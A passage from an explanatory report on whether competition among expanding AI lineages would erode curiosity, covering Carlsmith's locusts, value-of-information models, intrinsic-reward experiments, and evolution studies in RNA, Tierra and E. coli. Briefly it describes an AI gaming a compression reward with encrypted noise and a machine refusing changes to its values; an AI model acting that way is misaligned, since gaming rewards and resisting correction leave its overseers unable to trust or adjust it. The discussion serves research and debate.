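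Carlsmith thinks the drift towards wanting resources for their own sake could push all competitors some way towards being locusts. A lineage might carry out the expansion in Shulman's plan perfectly and then have nobody who wants to start exploring. During the expansion, its terminal curiosity might exist only as stored instructions, with no colonist wanting or enjoying exploration.

Shulman's example was a race between two civilisations, but agents with different values can also compete within one. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) expects selection within a civilisation to matter far more than selection between civilisations, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. It uses the name "convergent preemptive colonization argument" for the idea that agents can expand first and pursue their other values later. The paper accepts this argument as a reason to expect weak selection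 both within and between civilisations, though it considers Shulman's version clearly open to challenge.

In the discussion under the post, its author considered a civilisation in which some members want to expand at any cost and others only if they can do it safely. If the two groups raced separately, those who accept any risk would probably win. If the cautious members instead joined the others' project to make it safer, they would slow it down, and the project would gradually push out everyone who kept insisting on safety. The same could happen to surveyors on an expedition made up mostly of locusts. The locusts would welcome a surveyor who promised to explore only at the end, provided they believed the promise, but a request for even one detour would give them a reason to doubt it.

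### Races that everyone regrets and contests that one side wants

The most serious exception to strategy-stealing in Carlsmith's talk is a locust, an agent that doesn't want the resources for anything. A locust that arrives in a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maker and a curious agent wouldn't want to copy that, because both hope to have a galaxy left when the race is over. Carlsmith used the 1 per cent only as an illustration and said he was no expert on whether burning a galaxy would bring any such advantage.

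Carlsmith distinguished this from a race that all the participants regret. In an arms race, for example, both countries would rather have smaller arsenals and more money for other things, but each builds weapons because the other does. The race to burn the cosmic commons works the same way when all the racers have some later use for the stars. Everyone gains by stopping such a race, so it can end through agreement, and Carlsmith was optimistic that better technology would make agreements easier to keep. He thought that *Meditations on Moloch* did not separate this problem clearly enough from a contest that one party wants. Locusts would not regret the burning. They like building weapons, so they would not regret an arms race either, and holding back in the hope that they will do the same is useless.

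The lottery for an empty galaxy shows how much worse the second situation can be. In this lottery, each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. Suppose two agents each own half a galaxy's worth of resources and can burn some of them to compete for a new galaxy between them. The curious agent values all its stars equally, wherever they are. The table shows what it does and what it finishes with, in galaxies.

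| Rival | Curious agent burns | Share of the new galaxy it wins | What it has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to split the galaxy | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Also wants stars left over, but makes no agreement | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Locust that burns everything it owns | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the curious agent could burn its whole half and win half of the new galaxy, but it would finish with only 0.5. It does better by letting the locust take most of the new galaxy. The locust then holds 71 per cent of a galaxy, which it will burn to compete for the next one.

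The model also gives reason to doubt that locusts are beyond bargaining. Suppose the curious agent offers the locust three-quarters of the new galaxy without a contest. The locust would get more of the galaxy than by fighting and would keep its own half to burn on the way to the next. The curious agent would finish with 0.75 instead of 0.59. A locust that cares about how much it settles should accept if it trusts the offer. Carlsmith's claim is therefore strongest for a locust that values the burning or the fighting itself. The curious agent could make a deal with a locust that wants only territory, but it would then face a richer locust at the next galaxy, and near the end of the race there are few galaxies left to give away.

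Carlsmith admitted that the example is a little unfair, because it lets him choose the most awkward rival from all possible value systems, and the process that produces competitors may never produce that one. He still concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways and that the best futures would probably require limits on agents with locust-like values. He was uneasy about such limits, since the power to impose them could be misused.

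### Curiosity that can wait and curiosity that cannot

None of these writers worked out what the plan means for curiosity. The cases below are illustrations reasoned from the earlier models, and no published result supports them.

In the doubling model, a lineage that wants to know what every moon is made of, and diverts 1 per cent of its growth to surveys from the start, has 63 per cent of its starting odds left by the time no unclaimed stars remain, whereas it keeps its full odds if it waits. Waiting 100 million years for the front to move on takes about 1 per cent of the lifetime of a star like the Sun, and most moons will look much the same afterwards. Questions in mathematics can wait without any loss, since their answers cannot change.

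The race may destroy some of the moons, but a lineage that wants only knowledge can record them first. A map of an Earth-sized planet, with 100 bits per square metre of surface, would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits. At the storage density Armstrong and Sandberg calculated for diamond, this would fit in about a millionth of a gram. The colonists would have to survey much of the material anyway to mine it. They would lose only what the map leaves out and short-lived things that nobody was there to record, such as an exploding star or a species that dies out on its own.

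Such a lineage may even be better placed than a paperclip maker. The paperclip maker needs matter at the end of the race, so each world it burns for fuel leaves it less to make paperclips from. For a lineage that wants knowledge, a world it has fully recorded has little value except as fuel, so it could burn such worlds almost as freely as a locust does, keeping only enough to go on exploring elsewhere.

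An agent that values untouched worlds is in a much weaker position, because it can't dismantle a world now and make it untouched again later. Suppose each of its colonies leaves a tenth of its usable material alone. If that makes its stock at launch 10 per cent smaller, Hanson's frontier model with 12 seeds makes its wave about 2 per cent slower. By the time its rivals have crossed the Milky Way, it is 2,000 light-years behind, or 20 flights of 100 light-years. A paperclip maker would use the same tenth to launch more probes and make up the loss elsewhere.

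How much the agent loses depends on what it wants. If it wants as many untouched worlds as possible, it can still follow Shulman by dismantling the worlds it reaches early and sparing the ones it reaches late. About half the stars are in the outer fifth of the sphere's radius, so it could sacrifice many worlds near home and still keep most of what it wanted. But if it regards altering any untouched world as wrong, even to preserve more of them later, it takes the full loss at every one it reaches.

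A refusal of that kind could also block progress. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* imagined that a civilisation can complete its technology only by covering half of its planets with computer chips. Agents unwilling to do this would lose to the others. The commenter added that the outcome depends on how many routes lead to complete technology, since agents that rule out one route may be able to take another. An untouched world is also hard to defend, because guarding it properly may mean building on it or close by.

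For an agent that cannot put off exploring, the worst time to explore is the beginning. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post on who might come to control the solar system, gives figures for a race to surround the Sun with solar panels, in which each generation of panels powers the mining for the next. On the post's assumptions, which its author says rest partly on subjective judgement, a rival that starts four years late would need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up, or 40 billion dollars if the leader began with 500 million.

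That is roughly a factor of three per year. An agent that left its machines idle for the first year to explore would be about as badly off as one that started on time with a third of the money. A year of exploring after the race would use about one ten-billionth of the Sun's lifetime output. The slow starter could eventually catch up, because the Sun's light is limited and both agents could reach the same limit. But according to the post, the first mover would have around five times as much energy as the second after about 36 years, and could use it to destroy its rival before the gap closed.

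A lineage that cannot put off exploring until it has expanded may still do well if a few members can explore throughout while the rest build, since giving up a thousandth of its growth would hardly reduce its share. If all its members had to explore, and this took a tenth of their growth, the lineage would lose nearly all of its share.

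## When exploring pays, and whether it becomes a drive

An agent that never explores misses things that would help it grow, so competition should favour some exploring, even though the comparisons so far have mostly treated it as a drain on resources that a lineage takes on early, late or never. Competition could favour exploring without favouring agents that want to explore for its own sake.

### A known deposit and an untested one

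Suppose an agent mines metal to build copies of itself, and each trip to a deposit it knows brings back 10 tonnes. A nearby deposit that nobody has tested has a 30 per cent chance of yielding 20 tonnes a trip and a 70 per cent chance of being empty. One trip is enough to find out which.

On average, that first trip brings back 6 tonnes, 4 fewer than the known deposit would yield. If the untested deposit is rich, the agent gains an extra 10 tonnes on every later trip. If it is empty, the agent goes back to the known deposit. So the test adds an average of 3 tonnes to each later trip.

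| Trips left | Always use the known deposit | Test the other one first | Average gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 123 | 23 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,293 | 293 |

The value of information here is 3 tonnes for each later trip, and the agent gives up 4 tonnes to get that information. It should therefore test the untested deposit if it has three or more trips left, including the current one. On its last trip, it should ignore the deposit, however little is known about it.

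The value of exploring also grows with the number of agents that can use the answer. If a thousand copies have ten trips each, one copy can test the deposit at a loss of 4 tonnes and tell the others, and together they gain an average of 27,000 tonnes. If all thousand went to look on their first trip because they wanted to see for themselves, they would lose 4,000 tonnes to learn the same fact.

If there are many untested deposits with the same odds, the agent should keep testing new ones until it finds a rich one or has only two trips left. With plenty of time, this takes three or four tests on average. After that it has no reason to test another. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* describes the textbook version, a row of levers that pay out different amounts. The best player tries some of them, estimates how much they vary, and then pulls one lever until time runs out.

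An agent with terminal curiosity would keep testing, and would lose an average of 14 tonnes of metal with each further test. If one trip in every hundred were such a test, it would bring back 0.7 per cent less metal. If its growth fell by the same fraction, its odds against an incurious rival would fall to about 72 per cent of their starting value while the two grew from one star to 10²⁰ stars.

Exploring need not end if the world keeps changing. Suppose the second option is a trading partner whose terms change at random every ten trips. The agent should test it again at the start of every ten, for as long as it trades. But if the terms change every two trips, the agent should never test, because the result goes out of date before the agent can gain enough from it to justify the test. Exploring is therefore most useful in a world that changes at a moderate rate.

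The essayist Gwern gave similar conditions in a comment under *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. The environment must be novel enough that an agent cannot memorise the best response, but not so novel that learning is useless. The agent must also be able to use and remember what it learns, and live long enough for the learning to be worthwhile. Gwern pointed out that plants are never curious, herbivores are not very curious, and the young are much more curious than the old.

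### Why animals have a drive

No animal works out a table like the one above. According to an influential theory by the psychologist Clark Hull, all motivation comes instead from needs such as hunger and thirst, and everything else an animal seeks becomes attractive because it has led to food, water or relief in the past. On this theory, a rat explores because exploring has led it to food.

Animal experiments contradict the view that exploration is only a learned way to get food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, recount experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach them. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. In a 1950 study by Harry Harlow, rhesus monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any reward. If these animals had merely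 learned that exploring leads to food, their interest should have faded once the food stopped coming, but it lasted. Children also explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring is rewarded. Singh and colleagues concluded that the motivation is innate, a product of evolution.

One reason for evolution to do this is that the animal lacks the figures to calculate what exploring is worth. To value the untested deposit, the agent had to know the 30 per cent and the 20 tonnes, which are facts about many deposits. A kitten has lived only a short time in one place. Its ancestors lived in many places, and those that investigated about as much as was worthwhile left more descendants. Genes can pass on a rough preference for looking at unfamiliar things much more easily than they can pass on a map of wherever the kitten will be born.

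The benefit may also come too late for the animal to learn from it. Gwern gives the example of a kitten that falls over its own paws while it pounces on pretend prey. An adult cat that hunted so badly would starve, so the kitten has to practise months before it needs the skill. Practising brings it no food at that age, and it practises because it wants to.

A built-in wish like this is crude, and selection takes many generations to adjust it. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of lightning. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor was angry, and students today often find the far more useful mathematical explanation boring. Our curiosity is much older than science and doesn't reliably lead us to the most valuable facts.

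### A search through 54,000 rewards

Singh and colleagues tested in simulation whether selection would produce such a drive. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a number called the reward. A designer who wants a program to find food would normally give it a reward for eating. Singh and colleagues instead kept what the program collects separate from what its designer, or evolution, would measure. They called the second quantity fitness and looked for the reward that produced the most of it:

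r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of a creature that learns from the reward r in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The candidates include a reward for fitness alone, so the best reward does at least as well as that one. It can do better only if the creature learns or plans imperfectly in a way that a different reward makes up for. A creature that already made the best possible use of its information would gain nothing from a different reward.

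Each simulated creature lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout a creature's life, but their corners could differ between environments. A closed box held food. When the creature opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the creature had to eat the food during that step or lose it. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing again at each step. Fitness was the number of times the creature ate.

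The researchers evaluated 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the boxes' states and the creature's hunger. In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The table shows the best reward function they found for each version.

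| State of the creature and the boxes | Food throughout life | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
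| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both reward functions give the creature a reward for eating, but they also favour the half-open state over other hungry states. The creature can reach that state only by opening a box, so this reward makes it play with boxes, even though opening one does not by itself feed it.

The play mattered most when there was no food in the first half of life. The creature learned to reach and open both boxes during that time, so it could eat efficiently as soon as food appeared. A wish for food alone could not have taught it this in advance. Even knowing that food was coming would have given it no reason to prepare, because its learning rule discounted the future by 1 per cent a step, so a meal 10,000 steps away counted for about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a meal now.

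In both versions, the best reward function led to more eating over a lifetime than the best function that rewarded only eating. Creatures with the best function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Creatures rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which took ten steps on average, longer than walking to the other box.

More play was not always better. Some reward functions led creatures to keep both boxes open even more often than the best one did, but those creatures did not take the time to eat. Selection for fitness would remove too much play as surely as too little.

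The creature also did some exploring without being rewarded for it. The best function that rewarded only eating assigned a small negative number to every hungry state. The creature's initial value estimates were close to zero, so the actions it had tried soon looked worse than those it hadn't, and it kept trying new ones. Functions that assigned zero to hungry states did much worse.

Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no sharp line between rewards for things like food and rewards for things like play. Both are built in and differ only in how directly they lead to reproductive success. If this is right, an animal can value curiosity for its own sake even though selection keeps it only because it is useful.

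This is an old and very simple experiment, and its relevance to competing AI agents is limited. The creature was rewarded for opening boxes, which it did thousands of times, so the reward was closer to a taste for handling things than for novelty. Each creature lived alone, and none could change its own reward. Most importantly, each creature started life without knowing where anything was. If it could have copied what earlier creatures had learned about all six possible arrangements of the boxes, it would have needed to check at most three corners to find out which arrangement it faced. It could then have waited for the food without playing at all.

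### Millidge's case for competition

At a workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025, Beren Millidge discussed values like curiosity in a talk on what he calls AI polytheism, a future with perhaps trillions of competing AI systems and no single one in charge. He asked whether competition in that future would destroy values, as Alexander feared.

Millidge's first evidence was the enormous variety of plankton, which exists even though the ocean looks much the same everywhere and plankton compete intensely for what it offers. He gave three reasons why one species does not take over. Getting better at any one thing brings diminishing returns. An organism has limited energy, so it must give up one ability to improve another. And each new species creates openings for others to live on it or around it.

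Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a trait's advantage depends on how common the trait is. When one species spreads, others gain more by specialising in countering it, so its advantage shrinks and species with unrelated strategies do better. Millidge compared this to a political coalition that forms against whoever is about to take over.

Exploring can work the same way. Suppose that in a made-up population, an agent that explores earns 12 units on average, after its costs. An agent that copies others' discoveries earns 10 units if nobody explores and 18 if everyone else does, and its earnings rise in a straight line in between. When a tenth of the agents explore, a copier earns 10.8, so explorers do better and become more common. When half explore, a copier earns 14, so explorers become rarer. The population settles with a quarter of its agents exploring, where both types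 earn 12.

So competition can sustain some exploring indefinitely without any law to protect it. But the population would reach the same balance if every agent explored a quarter of the time because doing so was useful. Rarity doesn't protect a taste for exploring beyond this point, because a useless survey uses the same resources whether one agent in ten likes such surveys or one in a million.

Frequency-dependent selection may help curiosity more by keeping conditions changing. If rivals keep finding ways to counter whatever works, an agent's knowledge of them goes out of date and it has to learn again, as a trader does when a partner keeps changing its terms. Hanson's frontier model excludes most of this change by assuming that technology has stopped improving, though its colonists still look ahead for open oases.

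Millidge described play and curiosity as simple exploration drives. A creature that learns by trial and error has to explore, and these drives push it to try things beyond what it already does well so that it keeps improving. He thinks many mammals share these drives, along with affection and anger, because they help in competition.

Millidge also disagreed with Alexander about spare resources, which *Meditations on Moloch* lists among the things that protect what people value. Millidge thinks they mostly produce random drift, and most drift leads to strange things we wouldn't value either. If he is right, curiosity has its best chance where it is useful. A defender of Alexander could accept this account of how curiosity began and still argue that a curious species needs spare resources to pursue its curiosity further than is useful.

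Millidge listed conditions under which competition could produce recognisable values. Many agents should have roughly equal power and be able to gain from trade. They must need to guard against cheating, remember past dealings and communicate well enough to cooperate. These conditions all concern values such as kindness and fairness, but curiosity can benefit even a solitary animal with no reputation and nobody to trade with.

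His remaining condition, that agents cannot work everything out, does apply to curiosity. On his account, a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" is a shortcut that saves people from calculating each time whether stealing is worth the trouble. An agent that could do the whole calculation would cooperate whenever this benefited it and would have no values in the usual sense. Similarly, a wish to look into unfamiliar things is a shortcut for estimating the value of information. Millidge raised the possibility that AIs will be clever enough to do without such shortcuts.

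### The reply that strategic agents need no drive

The most detailed criticism came in a comment on the forum version of the talk. The commenter appears to be Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who discusses his views on "brain-like AGI" in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. The commenter argues that Millidge conflated two distinctions.

The first distinction is between terminal and instrumental goals. The second is between two ways of pursuing an instrumental goal. An agent may have worked out long ago that something is useful and now do it without thinking, or it may work out whether it is useful each time. Millidge's shortcuts could be either values or habits, and the comment argues that values and habits behave very differently.

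Habits are easy to drop. The comment gives the example of a child who learns to ask his parents whenever he wants to go somewhere, then stops almost at once when he grows up and no longer needs to. Someone who has used one kind of calendar for five years may switch after a short conversation. People adjust thousands of habits like these without difficulty, so it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Caring about a friend for his own sake is much more robust and doesn't stop when the friendship becomes inconvenient.

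Applied to curiosity, this means that an AI that understands strategy and its own thinking well enough can work out that it should explore. The commenter thought this was no harder than working out quantum mechanics. For the argument about curiosity, the comment cites a post by Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post is evidently *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, which argues that an AI can need to explore without needing to value exploration for its own sake.

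The comment also recalls an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the book's other author, saw in a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber suggested that an AI would do science and make art if it wanted to find ever shorter descriptions of what it observes. Science does help with that, but the AI could do better by building a machine that encrypts an endless string of zeros. It would watch what looks like random noise, then have the machine reveal the key. The noise would then have a very short description, and the AI could repeat this forever without learning anything about the world.

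So a drive that leads to exploring in ordinary surroundings may lead to something else in a mind with more options. A lineage with Schmidhuber's drive might become as absorbed in its puzzle machines as any locust is in expansion, and other lineages would probably outgrow it much sooner.

The reply weakens Millidge's argument at its most important point. Limited computing power does explain why agents need shortcuts, as he argued, but it doesn't explain why those shortcuts would be values, since habits work as well. The next question is when a drive would do better than either a calculation or a habit.

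### Drives, habits and calculations compared

Suppose that an agent that finds one of the untested deposits has ten trips left in half the cases and only one in the other half. An agent with a drive to test everything gains 23 tonnes in the first case and loses 4 in the second, an average gain of 9.5. An agent that first calculates whether testing is worthwhile will test only when it has ten trips left, and gains an average of 11.5 tonnes, minus whatever the calculation uses. The drive is better only if the calculation uses more than 2 tonnes each time.

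An animal may be unable to do the calculation at all, whereas software would need almost no compute for it. An agent that has worked out once that it should test whenever it has three or more trips left can follow that rule out of habit and still get the full 11.5. If the odds change, it can work out a new rule.

The agent with the drive brings back an average of 64.5 tonnes, 3 per cent less than the 66.5 brought back by the agent with the habit. If growth fell in proportion, the driven lineage's odds would fall to about a quarter of their starting value while the two lineages grew from one star to 10²⁰. Selection could narrow the gap by adjusting the drive, for example by making agents less curious when they have few trips left, as it seems to have done with old animals. A better-adjusted drive would lose fewer tonnes and more closely resemble a calculation.

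But an agent that relies on calculation can get stuck with a wrong estimate. Suppose it wrongly believes that an untested deposit has only a 10 per cent chance of being rich. With eight trips left, it expects to lose 1 tonne by testing, so it doesn't test, although testing would gain it 17 tonnes on average. Because it never tests, it never discovers the error. An agent that tested deposits out of curiosity would soon learn the true odds.

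The best argument for a drive to explore may be that the most valuable discoveries are often ones whose odds nobody could have stated beforehand. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a policy of investigating odd things because some have proved useful before, which works once there is a record of past surprises. Some agent has to explore without that record first, but in a lineage that copies its memories, this only has to happen once.

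An agent could also protect itself against wrong estimates without a drive to explore, by testing one deposit in fifty at random. Singh and colleagues' creatures acted at random some of the time, and Gwern noted that this crude method works surprisingly well for artificial learners, which can gather far more experience than one animal can.

Gwern went further and described how a population could explore well with no curious members. Each agent picks one theory about the world, with a chance equal to the theory's probability, and acts as if it were certainly true. In the example, about 30 of every 100 copies would be sure that the untested deposit was rich and go straight there, while the other 70 would be sure that it was empty. The population learns the answer from which copies succeed or fail. This method sends more copies than necessary, since one scout would have been enough, but it needs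 no coordination until the results come in.

Pooling experience removes much of the need for curiosity in other ways too. Kittens play because they can't start with a copy of an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with everything earlier robot cats had learned and need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its new body. AI systems can also learn from what humans have tried. Gwern pointed out that this includes huge amounts of video of people attempting foolish stunts.

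Pooling depends on fast communication. Copies in one data centre have it, but colonies at the front of a fast interstellar expansion would get news from behind very late, so they would have to explore for themselves. A colony with only a few agents could not leave the work to a few scouts. Still, each seed could carry all the knowledge its parent colony had when it left, so its agents would start out knowing far more than a newborn animal does.

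### How a drive could arise anyway

AI agents might get a curiosity drive from training rather than from selection. One commenter on *A mind needn't be curious* agreed that a superintelligence could explore because its plans called for it, but asked how it would become superintelligent. During training, a system can't yet work out what is worth learning. An extra reward for exploring lets it improve through free play when the main reward is rare, much as the box reward helped Singh and colleagues' creatures before the food appeared. Developers already write such rewards into some systems by hand. The commenter therefore expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives unless someone works hard to build them without.

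Training can also turn a useful strategy into something the system wants. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* says this might happen in language models, as it did in humans, but that a superintelligence would most likely just calculate when exploring is useful. It adds that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient.

Whether the AI would do that depends on what it cares about. The companion describes a machine that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It refuses an offer to make it want happiness instead, because there would then be fewer cubes, even though it can see that its changed self would be glad of the change. An AI that cared about exploring as an end would refuse to give up its curiosity for the same reason. But an AI that cared about something else and merely had an urge to investigate would have good reason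 to remove the urge, as a chess player might want to lose a sentimental attachment to his pawns.

Curiosity that an agent endorses could therefore survive as the agent becomes more intelligent, but this would not protect the agent's lineage from rivals that use fewer resources to explore. If agents acquire curiosity in training, that changes how many lineages start out curious, but not the selection pressure against them.

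### Enjoyment

Nothing in these arguments implies that selection would preserve appreciation. The box creatures learned to play, but their rewards were numbers in a table, and no one supposed that they enjoyed it. The chess program Stockfish beats the best humans without taking any pleasure in winning.

Singh and colleagues thought that evolution probably made exploring pleasant because exploring helped animals reproduce. Pleasure seems to be part of how the drive works in mammals, so selection for exploring also selected for enjoying it. In a mind with a different design, selection could favour exploring without favouring enjoyment of it. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* compares adding pleasure to a useful strategy with taking a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. The drug wouldn't help you buy groceries, and you might end up standing in the car park,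 opening and closing the door.

If enjoying exploration uses no resources and doesn't distract from the work, the enjoyment could last by luck, or because the most efficient way to build a good explorer also produces a mind that likes exploring. Mammals may have come to enjoy exploring for the second reason, but AI agents have engineers who could look for a more efficient design.

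## What selection removed and kept in observed populations

Researchers have watched selection act on molecules, computer programs, bacteria and animals, in one case for more than 60,000 generations. None of them measured terminal curiosity, and most of what they studied had no desires. But their experiments can test what the models assume about how quickly a population loses a trait that slows its copying and whether fierce competition leaves only one type.

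### RNA that only had to copy itself

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. Some of those genes code for the virus's coat, and others for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put the RNA in a test tube with ready-made enzyme and raw materials to see what would happen if only the speed of copying mattered.

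They let the copying run for 20 minutes, moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube, and repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. They cut the copying time in stages to 5 minutes, so each new tube received mostly the molecules that had finished first. The copying took less than 14 hours in total.

After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce viruses, and by the ninth Mills and colleagues found no full-length RNA. By the 74th the molecules had lost 83 per cent of their length. The enzyme was adding material 2.6 times as fast as it did with the original RNA, and because each copy was also shorter, new molecules appeared 15 times as fast.

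To keep up with the dilution, the RNA had to double about 3.6 times in each tube, or about 270 times over the whole experiment. Growing from one star to 10²⁰ takes a quarter as many doublings. The full-length RNA disappeared within the first 33 or so doublings. A lineage with a 1 per cent handicap would still have about 80 per cent of its starting odds by then, so the experiment shows how quickly selection removes lineages with a very large handicap but gives little evidence about small handicaps.

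According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises. In a second experiment covered by the review, the tubes contained a little ethidium bromide, which partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had gained three mutations and resisted the chemical better than the original did.

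The tubes resemble Bostrom's outsourcing scenario because the researchers supplied the enzyme that the virus normally helps to make, and the RNA then lost the genes for it. They were also a very poor setting for curiosity, because every tube held the same ingredients and there was nothing worth finding out.

### Programs that lived off one another

The biologist Thomas Ray built a computer world called Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how each run began with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The simulator occasionally flipped random bits, and once the memory was about 80 per cent full, it began deleting programs, mostly old or faulty ones.

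Each program received a slice of processor time in turn, and Ray could choose how long the slices were. If all slices were the same length, selection favoured short programs because they needed fewer turns to copy themselves. If slices were proportional to program length, size made no difference. If slices grew faster than program length, selection favoured long programs.

When the rule favoured short programs, many small parasites appeared. When it favoured long ones, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. Under the neutral rule, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within another million or two. Whether extra code helped a program therefore depended on the rule, which fits Bostrom's view that the way a society is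 set up partly determines which types are fit. But no program in Tierra could change the rule, whereas AI agents might also compete over their laws.

The parasites began with a single changed bit, which made a program misjudge its own length and give its offspring only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the copying instructions, but Tierra let programs read and run each other's code, so they used their neighbours' and, being shorter, outcompeted these hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites failed to copy themselves and died, and the hosts recovered. The agents in the previous section that copy others' discoveries also do well only while the agents they copy from are common.

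Ray had not designed any of the programs that evolved next. Some hosts of 79 instructions became immune, and parasites of 51 instructions evaded that immunity. Hyper-parasites captured parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites extinct. This left a population of close relatives, in which 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only beside others of their kind. Cheats of 27 instructions then invaded those groups.

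Parasites could also keep a population varied. With mutation switched off and a rule that favoured short programs, Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. He restarted the same community with one type of parasite added, and after 35 million instructions it still had 16 sizes, counting the parasite. This was one comparison, but it shows that some variety can survive harsh competition without a rule that protects it. It doesn't show that a taste for useless exploring would survive, because every host was just a program that copied itself.

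Tierra also weakens the hope that exact copying would remove the variation selection acts on. Ray found that once a community was complex enough, it kept evolving even without random errors, because parasites copied inexactly and moved pieces of code between programs.

Two communities of programs died out after the programs had grown about tenfold in length while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. Ray thought the programs might have become too long to copy accurately. Agents with long, complicated goals would face the same problem unless their copying became correspondingly more accurate.

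### Abilities that bacteria no longer used

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve nearly identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The only food the ancestral bacteria can use there is a little glucose. Researchers also freeze samples so they can compare later bacteria with their ancestors.

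Within 2,000 generations all twelve populations had lost the ability to live on ribose, another sugar. Mutants without the ability were 1 to 2 per cent fitter than their parents when grown on glucose. The doubling model with a small handicap roughly fits this result. With a 1 per cent advantage, the mutants' odds would double every 100 generations and so rise about a millionfold in 2,000.

Even so, selection alone might not have been enough. If one mutant had appeared among 5 million cells, a millionfold rise would have brought its descendants to only about a sixth of the population. But about 5 in every 100,000 cells lost the ability to use ribose in each generation, an unusually high rate. With that steady supply of new mutants, and ignoring all other mutations, fewer than one cell in 5,000 would still have had the ability after 2,000 generations.

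The mutations deleted some or all of the genes for using ribose, so a cell could lose the ability in one step but could hardly regain it. If AI agents could also lose curiosity more easily than they could regain it, they would lose it faster. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers never supplied ribose, so the ability was never useful in the experiment.

An ability can also disappear when nothing selects against it. Biologists first tried to track such losses in Lenski's populations by measuring how fast the bacteria respired on many foods. By 20,000 generations, respiration had fallen on nearly all the foods in most populations, and the biologists concluded that adapting to glucose had made the bacteria worse at using other foods.

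Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found a problem with this measurement. Respiration had fallen on glucose too, although the bacteria had become about 70 per cent fitter on it. They therefore compared how fast the bacteria and their ancestors grew on each food.

Six of the twelve populations had developed faults in DNA repair, which can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. Each case in the table is one strain on one food. Leiby and Marx give the totals and some of the counts for the two groups, and the rest follow by subtraction.

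| Populations | Faster growth than the ancestor at 20,000 generations | Slower at 20,000 | Faster at 50,000 | Slower at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal DNA repair | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
| Faulty DNA repair | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| All | 165 | 99 | 119 | 167 |

The populations with normal DNA repair still had more gains than losses after 50,000 generations, even though Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the earlier work had found declines. Most of the losses by then were in populations that copied their DNA badly. These bacteria also seemed to have damaged proteins, which often work better in cooler conditions. In 35 of the 61 cases where they could not grow on a food at all at 37°C, they could grow on it at 30°C. Bacteria with normal repair recovered in only 6 of 23 such cases.

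In *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on the study, Cooper (2014) attributed these later losses to an absence of selection and a steady supply of mutations. He still thought that selection on glucose explained some of the early losses. Researchers could not tell the two causes apart until the experiment had run for 25 years.

In Shulman's plan, the colonists may leave their wish to explore unused for billions of years. The evidence from bacteria suggests that an unused trait can last a long time if copying is accurate and the trait puts its carriers at almost no disadvantage. But bacteria don't have goals they can revise, so this evidence doesn't cover goals that change as an agent learns.

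It may also be hard to predict which unused traits will disappear. Leiby and Marx expected bacteria to lose more of their ability to grow on foods that they process very differently from glucose, or that need many extra genes, but neither expectation held.

### What the same bacteria gained

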